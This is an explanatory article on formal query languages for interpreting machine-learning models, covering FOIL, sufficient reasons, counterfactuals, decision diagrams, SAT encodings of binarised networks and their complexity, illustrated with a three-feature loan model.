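# Symbolic query languages for interpreting machine-learning models: Boolean and decision-tree designs compared with real-valued ones

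## What does it mean to query a model in a formal language?

A symbolic query language for machine learning is a formal language, usually a form of mathematical logic, in which a user can ask a precise question about a trained model and get a provably true answer. The question may concern a single decision (which of this applicant's details were enough to get the loan approved?) or the model as a whole (does it ever reject someone who has a guarantor?). Database theorists and logicians have been building general languages of this kind since 2021, as a branch of explainable AI, the study of why models produce their outputs.

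Most explanation methods come as separate tools, each with its own algorithm for one type of question. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) argued that no single type of question is enough and that users often need to combine several. They proposed a declarative language in which, much as with SQL, the user specifies what to find out and the software works out how to compute it. Because every formula in a logic has an exact meaning, the answer is faithful to the model by construction, whereas several popular explanation techniques can be wrong about the model. This guarantees only that the answer describes the model correctly. A proof that a bank's classifier never rejects an applicant with a guarantor doesn't show that this is a sensible way to lend money.

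### Running a model and querying it

Machine-learning practitioners often call it "querying" a model when they give it one input and read the output. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the simplest query. Database researchers use the word more broadly. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) gives the example of a table Employee(name, salary). A query can look up Anne's salary, count the salaries lower than hers, or check whether any two employees earn the same.

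A yes/no classifier can be queried if one thinks of it as a table of all the inputs it accepts. The table may be too long to write out, or even infinite if the features are numerical, but questions about its contents still have definite answers. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) write in *EXPLAINER* that "a model becomes an object over which one poses queries".

Querying a model overlaps with formal verification, in which engineers prove that a system meets a specification. In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) describes querying as the database version of model checking, one of the main verification techniques. Grohe hopes that a query language, unlike a fixed set of explanation types, will let users fit the question to the application and refine it after each answer.

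### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank decides on loans using three yes/no features, always listed in this order: J (the applicant has a stable job), H (the applicant owns a house) and G (the applicant has a guarantor). It accepts an application if and only if G holds or both J and H hold. This rule is a *Boolean model*, a function that takes n features with values 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Here n is 3, and an output of 1 means "accept".

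A *decision tree* is one way to write such a function. Each inner node tests one feature and has a branch for each value, and each leaf gives a decision. No path tests the same feature twice. The loan tree has three tests and four leaves. It tests G first and accepts if G is 1. If G is 0, it tests J and rejects if J is 0. If J is 1, it tests H, and accepts if H is 1 and rejects if H is 0.

A *full instance* gives every feature a value. For example, (1,0,1) represents an applicant with a stable job and a guarantor but no house. The model accepts five of the 2³ = 8 full instances, the four with a guarantor plus (1,1,0), and rejects (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0).

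A *partial instance* may leave features undefined, which the symbol ⊥ marks. In (1,⊥,⊥), the applicant has a stable job and the other two features are undefined. Each of the three features can be 0, 1 or ⊥, so there are 3³ = 27 partial instances, including the eight full ones. The symbol ⊥ means "whatever the value may be", not that the bank lacks the information and has to guess. A partial instance therefore represents a set of full instances, called its *completions*, which result from filling in the undefined features. A partial instance with k undefined features has 2ᵏ completions.

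*Subsumption*, written e ⊆ e′, means that e′ has the same value as the partial instance e on every feature defined in e, so e[i] = e′[i] for every position i at which e[i] is not ⊥. For example, (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,1,⊥) ⊆ (1,1,0), with the instance that has less information on the left each time. But (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (0,1,1) is false because the two instances have different values for the job feature.

### Reasons and counterfactuals

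The applicant (1,1,1) has all three features and gets the loan. One way to explain this decision is with a *sufficient reason*, a part of the input that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. There are eight parts to check, since each of the three features can be kept or left out.

| Part of (1,1,1) | Completions | Rejected among them | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
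| (⊥,⊥,⊥) | 8 | 3 | not sufficient |
| (1,⊥,⊥) | 4 | 1 | not sufficient |
| (⊥,1,⊥) | 4 | 1 | not sufficient |
| (⊥,⊥,1) | 4 | 0 | sufficient, minimal and minimum |
| (1,1,⊥) | 2 | 0 | sufficient and minimal |
| (1,⊥,1) | 2 | 0 | sufficient, but J is superfluous |
| (⊥,1,1) | 2 | 0 | sufficient, but H is superfluous |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | sufficient, but not minimal |

The full input is always a sufficient reason for itself, so people ask for something stricter. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any feature would leave it insufficient. Both (⊥,⊥,1) and (1,1,⊥) are minimal, because the guarantor alone settles the matter, and so do the job and the house together, but neither the job nor the house does so alone. A *minimum* sufficient reason has the fewest features possible, so only (⊥,⊥,1) qualifies. The difference matters a great deal for what a language can express, because checking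 that a reason is minimal means comparing it with its own parts, while checking that it is minimum means comparing its size with that of other reasons, which may share no features with it.

Terminology for sufficient reasons is inconsistent in the literature. The ExplAIner paper calls a sufficient reason a "weak abductive explanation" and a minimal one an "abductive explanation", and notes that other authors reserve "sufficient reason" for the minimal kind.

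The other common answer to "why?" is a *nearest counterfactual*, the closest input that gets the opposite decision. For Boolean features, the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. The applicant (1,1,1) would still get the loan after any single change, because the job and house are enough without the guarantor, and the guarantor is enough if either the job or the house is removed. The nearest rejected inputs are (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), each two changes away. This distance follows from the sufficient reasons, since a rejected input must differ from the applicant on at least one feature of each minimal sufficient reason, and the two reasons have no feature in common.

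In *From Explanations to Queries*, a talk built around a similar credit example, Arenas (2025) asks two questions that combine these notions. Is there one explanation that covers two different applicants? Is there an explanation for the first that fails to explain the second? In the loan model, the applicants (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) share the minimal sufficient reason (1,1,⊥), while (⊥,⊥,1) is a minimal sufficient reason only for the first. A query language can express both questions as new formulas built from existing ones, whereas a toolkit with a separate program for each explanation type would need new programs.

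One limitation is that a sufficient reason must hold for every completion, so an applicant of a kind the bank hardly ever sees counts as much as a typical one. A guarantee without exceptions requires this. Arenas lists how to include probabilities among the approach's open questions.

### First-order logic in plain words

Most of the languages in this field start from first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out its small vocabulary in full. *Variables* such as x and y stand for objects. *Predicates* express properties of objects or relations between them. *Connectives* (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") join statements together. The *quantifiers* are ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). To give a formula a truth value, one must also fix the *domain*, the collection of objects over which the quantifiers range.

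Let the domain be the eight full instances of the loan model, with predicates Accepted, Guarantor and House. Then

∀x (Guarantor(x) → Accepted(x))

means that the model accepts everyone who has a guarantor, which is true. The formula ∃x (Accepted(x) ∧ ¬Guarantor(x)) means that it accepts somebody without one, which is also true, and (1,1,0) is the witness. In both formulas a quantifier binds x, so the result is a plain yes or no. In Accepted(x) ∧ ¬House(x) nothing binds x, and logicians call it a *free* variable. It acts as a blank. A user can fill the blank with a particular applicant and get a yes or no, or can ask for every value that makes the formula true, which here gives (0,0,1) and (1,0,1). The second use is just what a database query does.

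"First-order" means that the quantifiers range over single objects of the domain, not over sets of them. First-order logic can still express sufficient reasons, which are about sets of features, if the domain contains all 27 partial instances. "There is a set of features" then becomes "there is a partial instance y". FOIL, the 2021 language of Arenas and colleagues, uses this method. The definition of a sufficient reason y for x then needs one quantifier: y ⊆ x, and for every full instance z with y ⊆ z, the model gives z and x the same decision.

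### What an answer costs

For a model with three Boolean features, one can answer any query by going through a table of every input and its output. Thirty features give about a billion full instances and about 206 trillion partial ones, but a decision tree over them may have only a few hundred nodes. The field's technical problem is to answer queries from the compact model without listing the inputs.

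The standard measure of difficulty is *data complexity*, which is how the computation needed to answer a fixed query grows with the size of the model (and of the instance the user wants explained). Fixing the query is reasonable because an explanation notion is a short formula that somebody writes once, while models vary in size.

P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists treat these problems as feasible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Checking a sufficient reason on a decision tree is in P. To test (1,1,⊥) on the loan tree, the algorithm starts at G and follows both branches because G is undefined. One branch leads directly to "accept". The other passes through J and then H, which are both 1, and also ends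 in "accept". Every reachable leaf is "accept", so the reason is sufficient. The algorithm visits each node at most once, however many completions there are.

*NP* is the class of problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof may take far longer. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. *coNP* is the class of problems for which a "no" has such a proof. "Does the model accept every applicant?" is of this type, since one rejected applicant proves that the answer is "no".

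How hard a query is to answer depends on the form of the model as well as on the question. Arenas and colleagues point out that "does the model accept any input?" is easy to answer for a decision tree, where one looks for an accepting leaf. The same question is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP) when the model is a propositional formula in conjunctive normal form, an "and" of "or" clauses, because it is then the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT).

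Most researchers believe that P is strictly smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a 2026 proof of an algebraic analogue, but the original question is still open. Hardness results about query languages therefore include the condition "unless P = NP".

An *NP oracle* is an idealised device that solves any problem in NP in one step, and Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with such an oracle. In practice, a SAT solver, which searches for satisfying assignments, serves as the oracle. The *polynomial hierarchy* extends beyond NP and coNP by alternating the quantifiers "there exists" and "for all". An example is whether there exists a choice of J and H that secures the loan for all values of G, which J = H = 1 does. For large formulas in general, questions of this form belong to the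 second level of the hierarchy, one above NP and coNP, and each further alternation adds a level.

Arenas and colleagues argue in the ExplAIner paper that Pᴺᴾ is an acceptable complexity target for an explanation language, even though a database designer would insist on P. They note that many explanation tasks are inherently hard, that the tree-based models are usually of moderate size, and that SAT solvers have already computed explanations for such models. The argument seems fair for decision trees, but it relies on experience with models of that size and does not automatically carry over to much larger ones.

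### What a language can refer to

Another decision tree also represents the loan model. It tests J first. If J is 0, it tests G and accepts only if G is 1. If J is 1, it tests H and accepts if H is 1; if H is 0, it tests G and accepts only if G is 1. This tree has four tests instead of three but makes the same decision on all eight inputs.

In a *black-box language*, a formula can refer only to inputs and outputs, so every query has the same answer for both trees. A query is *model-agnostic* if its answer depends only on the function the model computes, as is the case for sufficient reasons and counterfactuals. A *white-box language* also has symbols for the model's parts. "How many tests does the tree contain?" is a white-box query, and its answer is three for one tree and four for the other. For neural networks, Grohe and colleagues give two examples: which hidden neurons contribute little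 to the output on a given input, and whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons. The two kinds of language differ in what the user can mention in a query, but software that answers a black-box query can still read the tree, and must do so to be fast.

The two main lines of work differ on the remaining choice, which is what values a feature may take. FOIL and its successors allow only 0 and 1. Arenas and colleagues chose this because it keeps the theory simple while still covering several practical cases. Grohe objects that most machine-learning models have both a discrete part (the neurons and their connections) and a continuous part (the weights and the values that pass through them), and that a language must reflect both to give full access to the models. Among the languages that keep real numbers, first-order logic over the reals, or FO(R), is a black-box language whose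 quantifiers range over numbers, while FO(SUM) is a white-box language whose quantifiers range over neurons.

Suppose the loan model has a fourth condition, an income of at least 30,000. If this is a yes/no feature, the domain stays finite, with 16 full instances and 81 partial ones, and brute force could answer every question about the model. But an applicant who earns 29,900 and one who earns 12,000 both get a 0, and in the nearest counterfactual for each, meeting the income condition counts as one change. If income is a real number, the gaps are 100 and 18,000, but the inputs can no longer be listed and checked one by one.

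## How were Boolean classifiers and binarised networks questioned before a general language existed?

Between about 2018 and 2020, several research groups got exact answers from trained classifiers without a query language. They translated the model into a logical form with the same input-output behaviour, then used it to answer a fixed list of questions, with a separate algorithm for each. Some groups put most of the effort into the translation so that they could answer many questions quickly afterwards. Others encoded the model as a set of constraints, which takes little time, and ran a solver for each question. Research on both approaches continues, and the later query languages reuse their questions and much of their technique.

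### Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

A naive Bayes classifier starts with a prior probability for "yes", adjusts it for each feature as if the features were independent within each class, and outputs "yes" if the final probability reaches a threshold. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, started from the observation that such a classifier, however it is built, is a function from features to a yes/no decision. If the features are binary, this function is Boolean and can be written without probabilities.

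They used *ordered decision diagrams*. In the binary version, the OBDD, every path tests the features in the same order (though it may skip some), and branches that continue identically can share their continuation. Neither is true of decision trees in general. The second loan tree above, which tests J first, contains two identical nodes that test G. Merging them gives an OBDD with three tests, in the order J, H, G. Merging can save far more on larger models. A decision tree that checks whether an odd number of 30 features are 1 needs about a billion leaves, whereas an OBDD needs 59 tests, because all that matters at each step is whether the count so far is odd or even. Ordered decision diagrams in general also allow features with more than two values.

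One of their examples is a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. An applicant with all four gets an admission probability of 0.9971 but can't see from that number which features mattered. The compiled diagram yields three minimal sufficient reasons for the admission: experience and grades; experience, first-time application and exam; and first-time application, exam and grades. An experienced first-time applicant who failed the exam and has poor grades is rejected, and the only minimal sufficient reason is the failed exam together with the poor grades.

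Shih and colleagues also compiled a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes with 91.0% accuracy. The resulting diagram has 630 nodes and covers all 65,536 possible voting records. For one Republican, it gave 30 minimal sufficient reasons, the shortest containing nine votes. Computing the minimal reasons for a record took 0.02 seconds on average.

The difficult step is compiling the classifier into an OBDD. For a naive Bayes classifier with n features of at most b values each, the OBDD may need on the order of b^(n/2) nodes, and Shih and colleagues proved that compiling is NP-hard. Their proof relies on a useful property of OBDDs, which is that the accepted inputs can be counted in one pass. For a suitably built naive Bayes classifier, that count is enough to tell whether a list of whole numbers splits into two parts with equal sums, which is an NP-complete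 problem. A compiler that was always fast would therefore give a fast way to solve that problem too.

### What makes a circuit easy to question

*Knowledge compilation* is the study of such translations. Darwiche and Marquis compare the possible target forms by succinctness (how small the representation is) and tractability (which operations it supports in polynomial time). Arenas and colleagues point out in the FOIL paper that some small OBDDs have no small equivalent decision tree, and vice versa.

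A more general form is the *d-DNNF circuit*, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. It is a Boolean circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with three restrictions:

- "Not" applies only directly to a feature.
- The inputs of an "and" gate have no features in common (decomposability).
- No two inputs of an "or" gate can be true at once (determinism).

The loan rule G ∨ (J ∧ H) meets the first two conditions but not the third, since both sides of the "or" are true for the applicant (1,1,1). The equivalent formula G ∨ (¬G ∧ J ∧ H) meets all three. To count the accepted applicants, we multiply at each "and" and add at each "or", first doubling a branch's count for every feature that branch of the "or" leaves out. The left branch gives 4, because J and H are free, and the right branch gives 1, for a correct total of 5. The same procedure gives 4 + 2 = 6 on the first formula,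 because it counts (1,1,1) twice.

Counting accepted inputs also shows whether a reason is sufficient. With J and H fixed at 1, the circuit reduces to G ∨ ¬G, which accepts 1 + 1 = 2 inputs. The partial instance (1,1,⊥) has two completions, so the model accepts both and the reason is sufficient. The work grows with the size of the circuit, not with the number of completions. This is also why d-DNNF circuits are among the models for which Arenas and colleagues later showed that a SAT solver can answer any fixed ExplAIner query in a fixed number of calls.

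In *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020) catalogued questions about classifiers and, for each one, identified operations that are enough to answer it in polynomial time. A user can then pick the most compact representation of the classifier that supports those operations. Determining whether a feature is mandatory for a class requires fixing values and checking whether any input remains. Determining how frequent the feature is within the class also requires counting.

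The running example is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Its three trees classify fruit by whether it is sweet, green and round. The forest classifies a fruit as an apple only if it is round. It assigns no class to a sweet, green, round fruit, and it calls a fruit with none of the three properties both a grapefruit and a banana. Measured by shared inputs, bananas are closer to grapefruit than apples are, which suggests that something is wrong with the model. Such properties of the whole classifier would be hard to check by trying inputs if there were many more features.

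### Calling a solver directly

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, objected that a compiled representation can be exponentially large, and that the compiler of Shih, Choi and Darwiche worked only for Bayesian network classifiers. They proposed skipping compilation. If one can write the model as constraints, a solver can test whether part of an input is sufficient for the decision by searching for values for the remaining features that change the decision.

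Their procedure starts with the full input and tries to drop each feature in turn. If the solver finds no counterexample without the feature, the feature stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. For the loan applicant (1,1,1) in the order J, H, G, the procedure drops J and H but has to keep G, which gives (⊥,⊥,1). If it tries G first, it drops G and then has to keep both J and H, which gives (1,1,⊥). The procedure makes one solver call per feature and always returns a minimal reason, but which one it returns depends on the order, and it may not be the smallest.

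They tested this on neural networks with real-valued weights and one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, trained on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. The better of their two types of solver took less than a second on average to find a minimal sufficient reason, but it ran out of time on three datasets when searching for a minimum one. A minimum reason is harder to find because the solver must show that there *exists* a small set of features for which *all* completions agree, and a single call handles only one of these quantifiers.

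Images were much harder. For networks that only had to tell two handwritten digits apart in 784-pixel images, finding one minimal reason took about 53 seconds, and no minimum reason was found within an hour. The minimal reasons contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500, so they probably don't explain much to a person. When the procedure dropped pixels in reading order, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues got more natural-looking results by trying to drop the pixels far from the centre first.

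They also reported reasons of three to five votes for the neural networks' classification of the congressman, compared with nine for the compiled Bayesian classifier, and suggested that neural networks may generalise better or permit more efficient interpretation. Both methods give exact answers and were applied to different classifiers, so the shorter reasons are due to the networks, and the comparison is little use for judging the methods.

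### One binarised neuron

In a *binarised neural network*, every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. Engineers use these networks on phones and embedded devices because the networks need little memory and computation. They are also well suited to logical analysis.

Take a neuron with three inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, each +1 or −1, and weights +1, +1 and −1. It outputs +1 if

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1

and −1 otherwise. Each of the three terms contributes either +1 or −1. If k of them contribute +1, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 1 exactly when k is at least 2. Reading +1 as "true" and −1 as "false", the neuron outputs "true" when at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true. The arithmetic has become a *cardinality constraint*, a condition of the form "at least D of these statements hold".

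*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) showed how to translate every neuron in a binarised network into a Boolean formula. In practice, these networks still contain a real-valued bias for each neuron and real-valued parameters for batch normalisation, a rescaling step, but these only move the neuron's threshold. Since the weighted sum of ±1 inputs is a whole number, the threshold can be rounded up to the next whole number (or down, if the rescaling reverses the sign) without changing any output. This removes the real numbers while keeping the translation exact.

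### Turning layers into clauses

A SAT solver expects a formula in conjunctive normal form. If y stands for the output of the example neuron, six clauses are enough:

(¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬y ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (y ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (y ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (y ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

The first three clauses make y false when fewer than two of the statements hold, and the last three make y true when at least two hold. Writing out every combination doesn't scale. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would take about 10²⁹ clauses.

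Narodytska and colleagues instead used *sequential counters*. These introduce an extra variable r(i,j), which is true if at least j of the first i statements hold. This happens when j of the first i − 1 statements already hold, or when j − 1 of them hold and the i-th does too. For the example neuron, the output is r(3,2), which expands to (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂)). With this encoding, the neuron with 100 inputs needs about 5,000 extra variables and a few clauses for each.

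To encode a whole network, the output variables of each layer become the inputs of the next, and all the clauses are joined with "and". Further clauses express the question. To test whether small changes to a given image can fool the network, these clauses require that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε and that the predicted label is wrong. Any solution the solver finds is a misclassified image. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is robust on that image against every change within that limit.

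The test network had four internal layers, with 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and an output layer. It reached 95.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, 71% on a version with rotated digits and 70% on one with photographic backgrounds. The formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. Each solver had up to five minutes per image for 200 images from each dataset, with ε = 1. The SAT solver solved 180, 179 and 191 cases, respectively, while an integer-programming solver, which works on the arithmetic form, solved 130, 125 and 143.

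Larger changes made the dataset with backgrounds harder. At ε = 1 the solver proved the network robust on 138 of the 200 images. At ε = 5 it settled only 104 cases, and three of those were proofs of robustness. Each proof concerns a single image, so even proofs for all 200 images would not have shown that the network is robust in general.

### Turning a network into a circuit

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, took the compilation route. Their networks have 0/1 inputs and neurons that output 0 or 1, but the weights can be any real numbers. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

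1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

This is the same example neuron, which outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and ¬C hold. The network is therefore a Boolean model whenever its inputs and activations are binary. Binary weights are convenient but not required.

An OBDD for this neuron can test C first. If C is 0, one more true statement is needed from A and B; if C is 1, both are needed. The diagram then tests A. The cases "C is 0 and A is 0" and "C is 1 and A is 1" both leave everything to B, so they share one node, and four tests suffice. Written as a d-DNNF, the same function is

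(¬C ∧ (A ∨ (¬A ∧ B))) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B).

The general method also lets two partial inputs share a node if they leave the same features to test and the same threshold to reach. For whole-number weights this gives a diagram with on the order of n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. A binarised neuron therefore always has a small diagram. Real weights have to be rounded first, and keeping more digits takes more memory. Single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, reached about 97.8% accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. At five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

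Connecting the neurons' circuits gives a circuit for the whole network, but it is usually not tractable, because neurons in a layer share inputs and this breaks decomposability. Shi and colleagues therefore compiled the combined circuit into a *sentential decision diagram* (SDD), which is more general than an OBDD and more restricted than a d-DNNF. Combining two SDDs takes polynomial time, but the diagram can still grow exponentially over a long series of combinations.

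They did this for small convolutional networks, which scan an image with local filters, on black-and-white digits of 16 × 16 pixels. A network that tells 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy became an SDD with 5,900 nodes that matches the network on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. For one picture of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason consisted of three white pixels. The researchers could fill in the other 253 pixels so that the picture looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. Because the explanation is exact, it correctly describes what the network checks, even though those three pixels poorly describe what a 0 looks like.

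The compiled form can also be used to compute how many pixels must change, on average over all possible images, to flip the decision, which a single SAT call cannot do. For two networks that tell 1 from 2, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%, the averages were 11.77 and 3.62. However, nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images are noise. On the actual test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, a much smaller difference. Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which SAT-based methods scale better, while compilation supports more powerful analysis.

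### What has happened to the size limit

Later researchers improved the encodings. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the ±1 activations with 0/1 ones, which correspond directly to truth values, and uses constraints that tie a neuron's output to an "at least D" condition. *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) extends the compilation approach to counterfactuals, but identifies the compilation step, and how it scales with many features, as the main open problems. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) still focuses on making compilation efficient, and notes that methods which only sample a model's outputs can scale better, though without guarantees.

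*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a binarised network outputs +1 on at least one input is NP-complete. For a single neuron, one only has to check that the threshold D is no larger than the number of inputs, but the problem becomes hard when neurons are combined. Unless P = NP, every exact method will be slow on some networks, although it may do well on many that people actually train.

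### Comparing types of model by a fixed list of questions

One might call one type of model more interpretable than another if answering the same question about it takes less computation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this idea precise and used it to test common beliefs, such as that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks.

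They compared three types of Boolean model. The first is the *free binary decision diagram* (FBDD), which can test features in a different order on each path, unlike an OBDD, but never tests a feature twice on the same path. Decision trees and OBDDs are both special cases of FBDDs. The second is the *perceptron*, a single weighted sum with a threshold. The third is the *multilayer perceptron*, an ordinary neural network, here with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with 0).

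| Question | FBDDs | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a counterfactual within k changes? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this part of the input a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| How many completions does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

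The class #P is the counting counterpart of NP. Its standard problem is to count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which researchers widely believe is harder than any problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The loan model shows why the third question is easy to answer for perceptrons. It is a perceptron with weights 1 for J, 1 for H and 2 for G, and a threshold of 2. For the applicant (1,1,1), G supports the decision most, so it is the only feature we need to test to find out whether a single feature can be sufficient. With G fixed at 1 and the others at 0, the sum is 2, which meets the threshold, so G suffices. The same ranking gives the nearest counterfactual. Setting G to 0 lowers the sum from 4 to 2, which still passes, and setting one more feature to 0 lowers it to 1, which does not. Decision trees have no such ranking, because the importance of a feature depends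 on which other features are kept, and Barceló and colleagues proved the question NP-complete even for trees.

Counting reverses the order, since it is easy for decision trees and hard for perceptrons. A tree's branches don't overlap, so one can add up the number of inputs each branch covers, while counting for a perceptron amounts to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem. The perceptron count becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers, and an efficient algorithm can approximate it for any weights. Neither remedy works for multilayer perceptrons, under standard assumptions.

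So the results support the belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the view that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. Using a finer measure of complexity and a common assumption in complexity theory, they showed that finding a nearest counterfactual is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6 when weight precision is limited. These results all concern the worst case, and they don't claim that the results capture how well a person understands a model.

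Other papers extended the list of questions. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) used nine questions and found all of them tractable for decision trees and none for random forests or decision lists. Trees look better here than in the table above only because this list asks for any minimal sufficient reason, not the smallest one. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers semifactuals, which are changes that leave the decision unchanged ("even if you had no house, you would still get the loan"), and *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies explanations that only have to hold for the kinds of input the model normally receives.

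### Where a fixed list falls short

Each of these extensions needed its own definitions and proofs for each type of model. None of the lists includes combined questions, such as the earlier one about a reason shared by two applicants, and knowing how hard the listed questions are to answer does not show how hard a combination would be. For example, checking one sufficient reason for a decision tree is easy, but deciding whether a small one exists is NP-complete, although the second question only adds "there is" and a size limit to the first.

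The comparison of models has the same weakness. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged that their ranking depends on the questions they picked, and they left finding an approach independent of specific questions as a challenge for future research. A year later three of the four, Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux, proposed FOIL together with Arenas and Baez. FOIL replaces the list of questions with a logic, and types of model are judged by the computation needed to answer any question that the logic can express.

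## What can FOIL, the first general language, say about a model?

FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, is first-order logic with two predicates. Its variables range over all partial instances of a model. Pos(x) is true if x is a full instance that the model accepts, and ⊆ is the subsumption relation. Users have to build everything else from these predicates, equality, connectives and quantifiers. Arenas and colleagues kept the vocabulary this small because they wanted a minimal logic with a clean theory that others could extend.

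Pos is false for every partial instance with an undefined feature, even if the model accepts all its completions. In the loan model Pos therefore holds for five of the 27 partial instances and ¬Pos for the other 22, although only three of those are rejected applicants. To ask whether the model rejects anybody, one has to restrict the question to full instances:

∃y (Full(y) ∧ ¬Pos(y)), where Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y).

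Full(x) means that x cannot be extended to anything except itself. The instance (1,1,⊥) fails this test because (1,1,0) extends it, while (1,1,0) passes.

### What the undefined value does

FOIL has no symbols for individual features, so there is no direct way to write "x has a guarantor". Partial instances fill this gap, since (⊥,⊥,1) ⊆ x is true for exactly those applicants who have one. FOIL has no names for particular instances either. The formula therefore contains a free variable, as in u ⊆ x, and the user supplies (⊥,⊥,1) as the value of u. Arenas and colleagues call free variables used in this way *parameters*. The query

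∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x)

asks whether the model accepts anybody who fits the description u. For u = (0,⊥,0), the answer is no, because the bank never lends to someone with neither a job nor a guarantor. For u = (0,⊥,⊥), it is yes.

Without ⊥, the domain would contain only full instances. Since a full instance subsumes only itself, ⊆ would mean the same as "equals". Users could still ask whether the model accepts at least three inputs, but they couldn't ask anything about features.

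Parameters are just as necessary. Suppose someone reorders the features of a model, or swaps 0 and 1 throughout for one of them. The relation ⊆ between partial instances keeps the same structure, so every formula without parameters has the same answer as before. Such a formula can't single out the guarantor feature, or even treat having a guarantor differently from lacking one. Take the question of whether an applicant can ever lose the loan by having more in their favour. With the parameter u = (1,1,1), one can write it as

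∃x ∃y (Pos(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ ¬Pos(y) ∧ ∀z ((z ⊆ u ∧ z ⊆ x) → z ⊆ y)).

Every part of (1,1,1) contains only 1s and ⊥s, so the last condition means that y has a 1 wherever x does. The formula is false for the loan model, which never penalises an applicant for having a job, a house or a guarantor.

### From completions to reasons

Two further abbreviations describe what happens to all the completions of a partial instance:

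AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y))

AllNeg(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → ¬Pos(y))

AllPos(x) is true if the model accepts every completion of x, and AllNeg(x) is true if it rejects every one. The formula for AllNeg doesn't need Full, because Pos is false for instances that are not full. In the loan model, AllPos holds for 11 partial instances: the nine with G = 1, plus (1,1,⊥) and (1,1,0). AllNeg holds for five, such as (⊥,0,0). The remaining 11 have both accepted and rejected completions, so "not AllPos" is much weaker than "AllNeg".

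With these abbreviations, a sufficient reason y for an applicant x is

SR(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y)).

The last two conditions ensure that every completion of y gets the same decision as x. Take the applicant (0,0,0), whom the bank rejects. Three parts of this application satisfy AllNeg: (0,0,0) itself, (0,⊥,0) and (⊥,0,0). For a minimal sufficient reason, one adds that no smaller part will do:

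MSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z ((z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x,z)) → z = y).

This removes (0,0,0) and leaves two reasons for the rejection. One is that the applicant has no guarantor and no job, and the other is that the applicant has no guarantor and no house.

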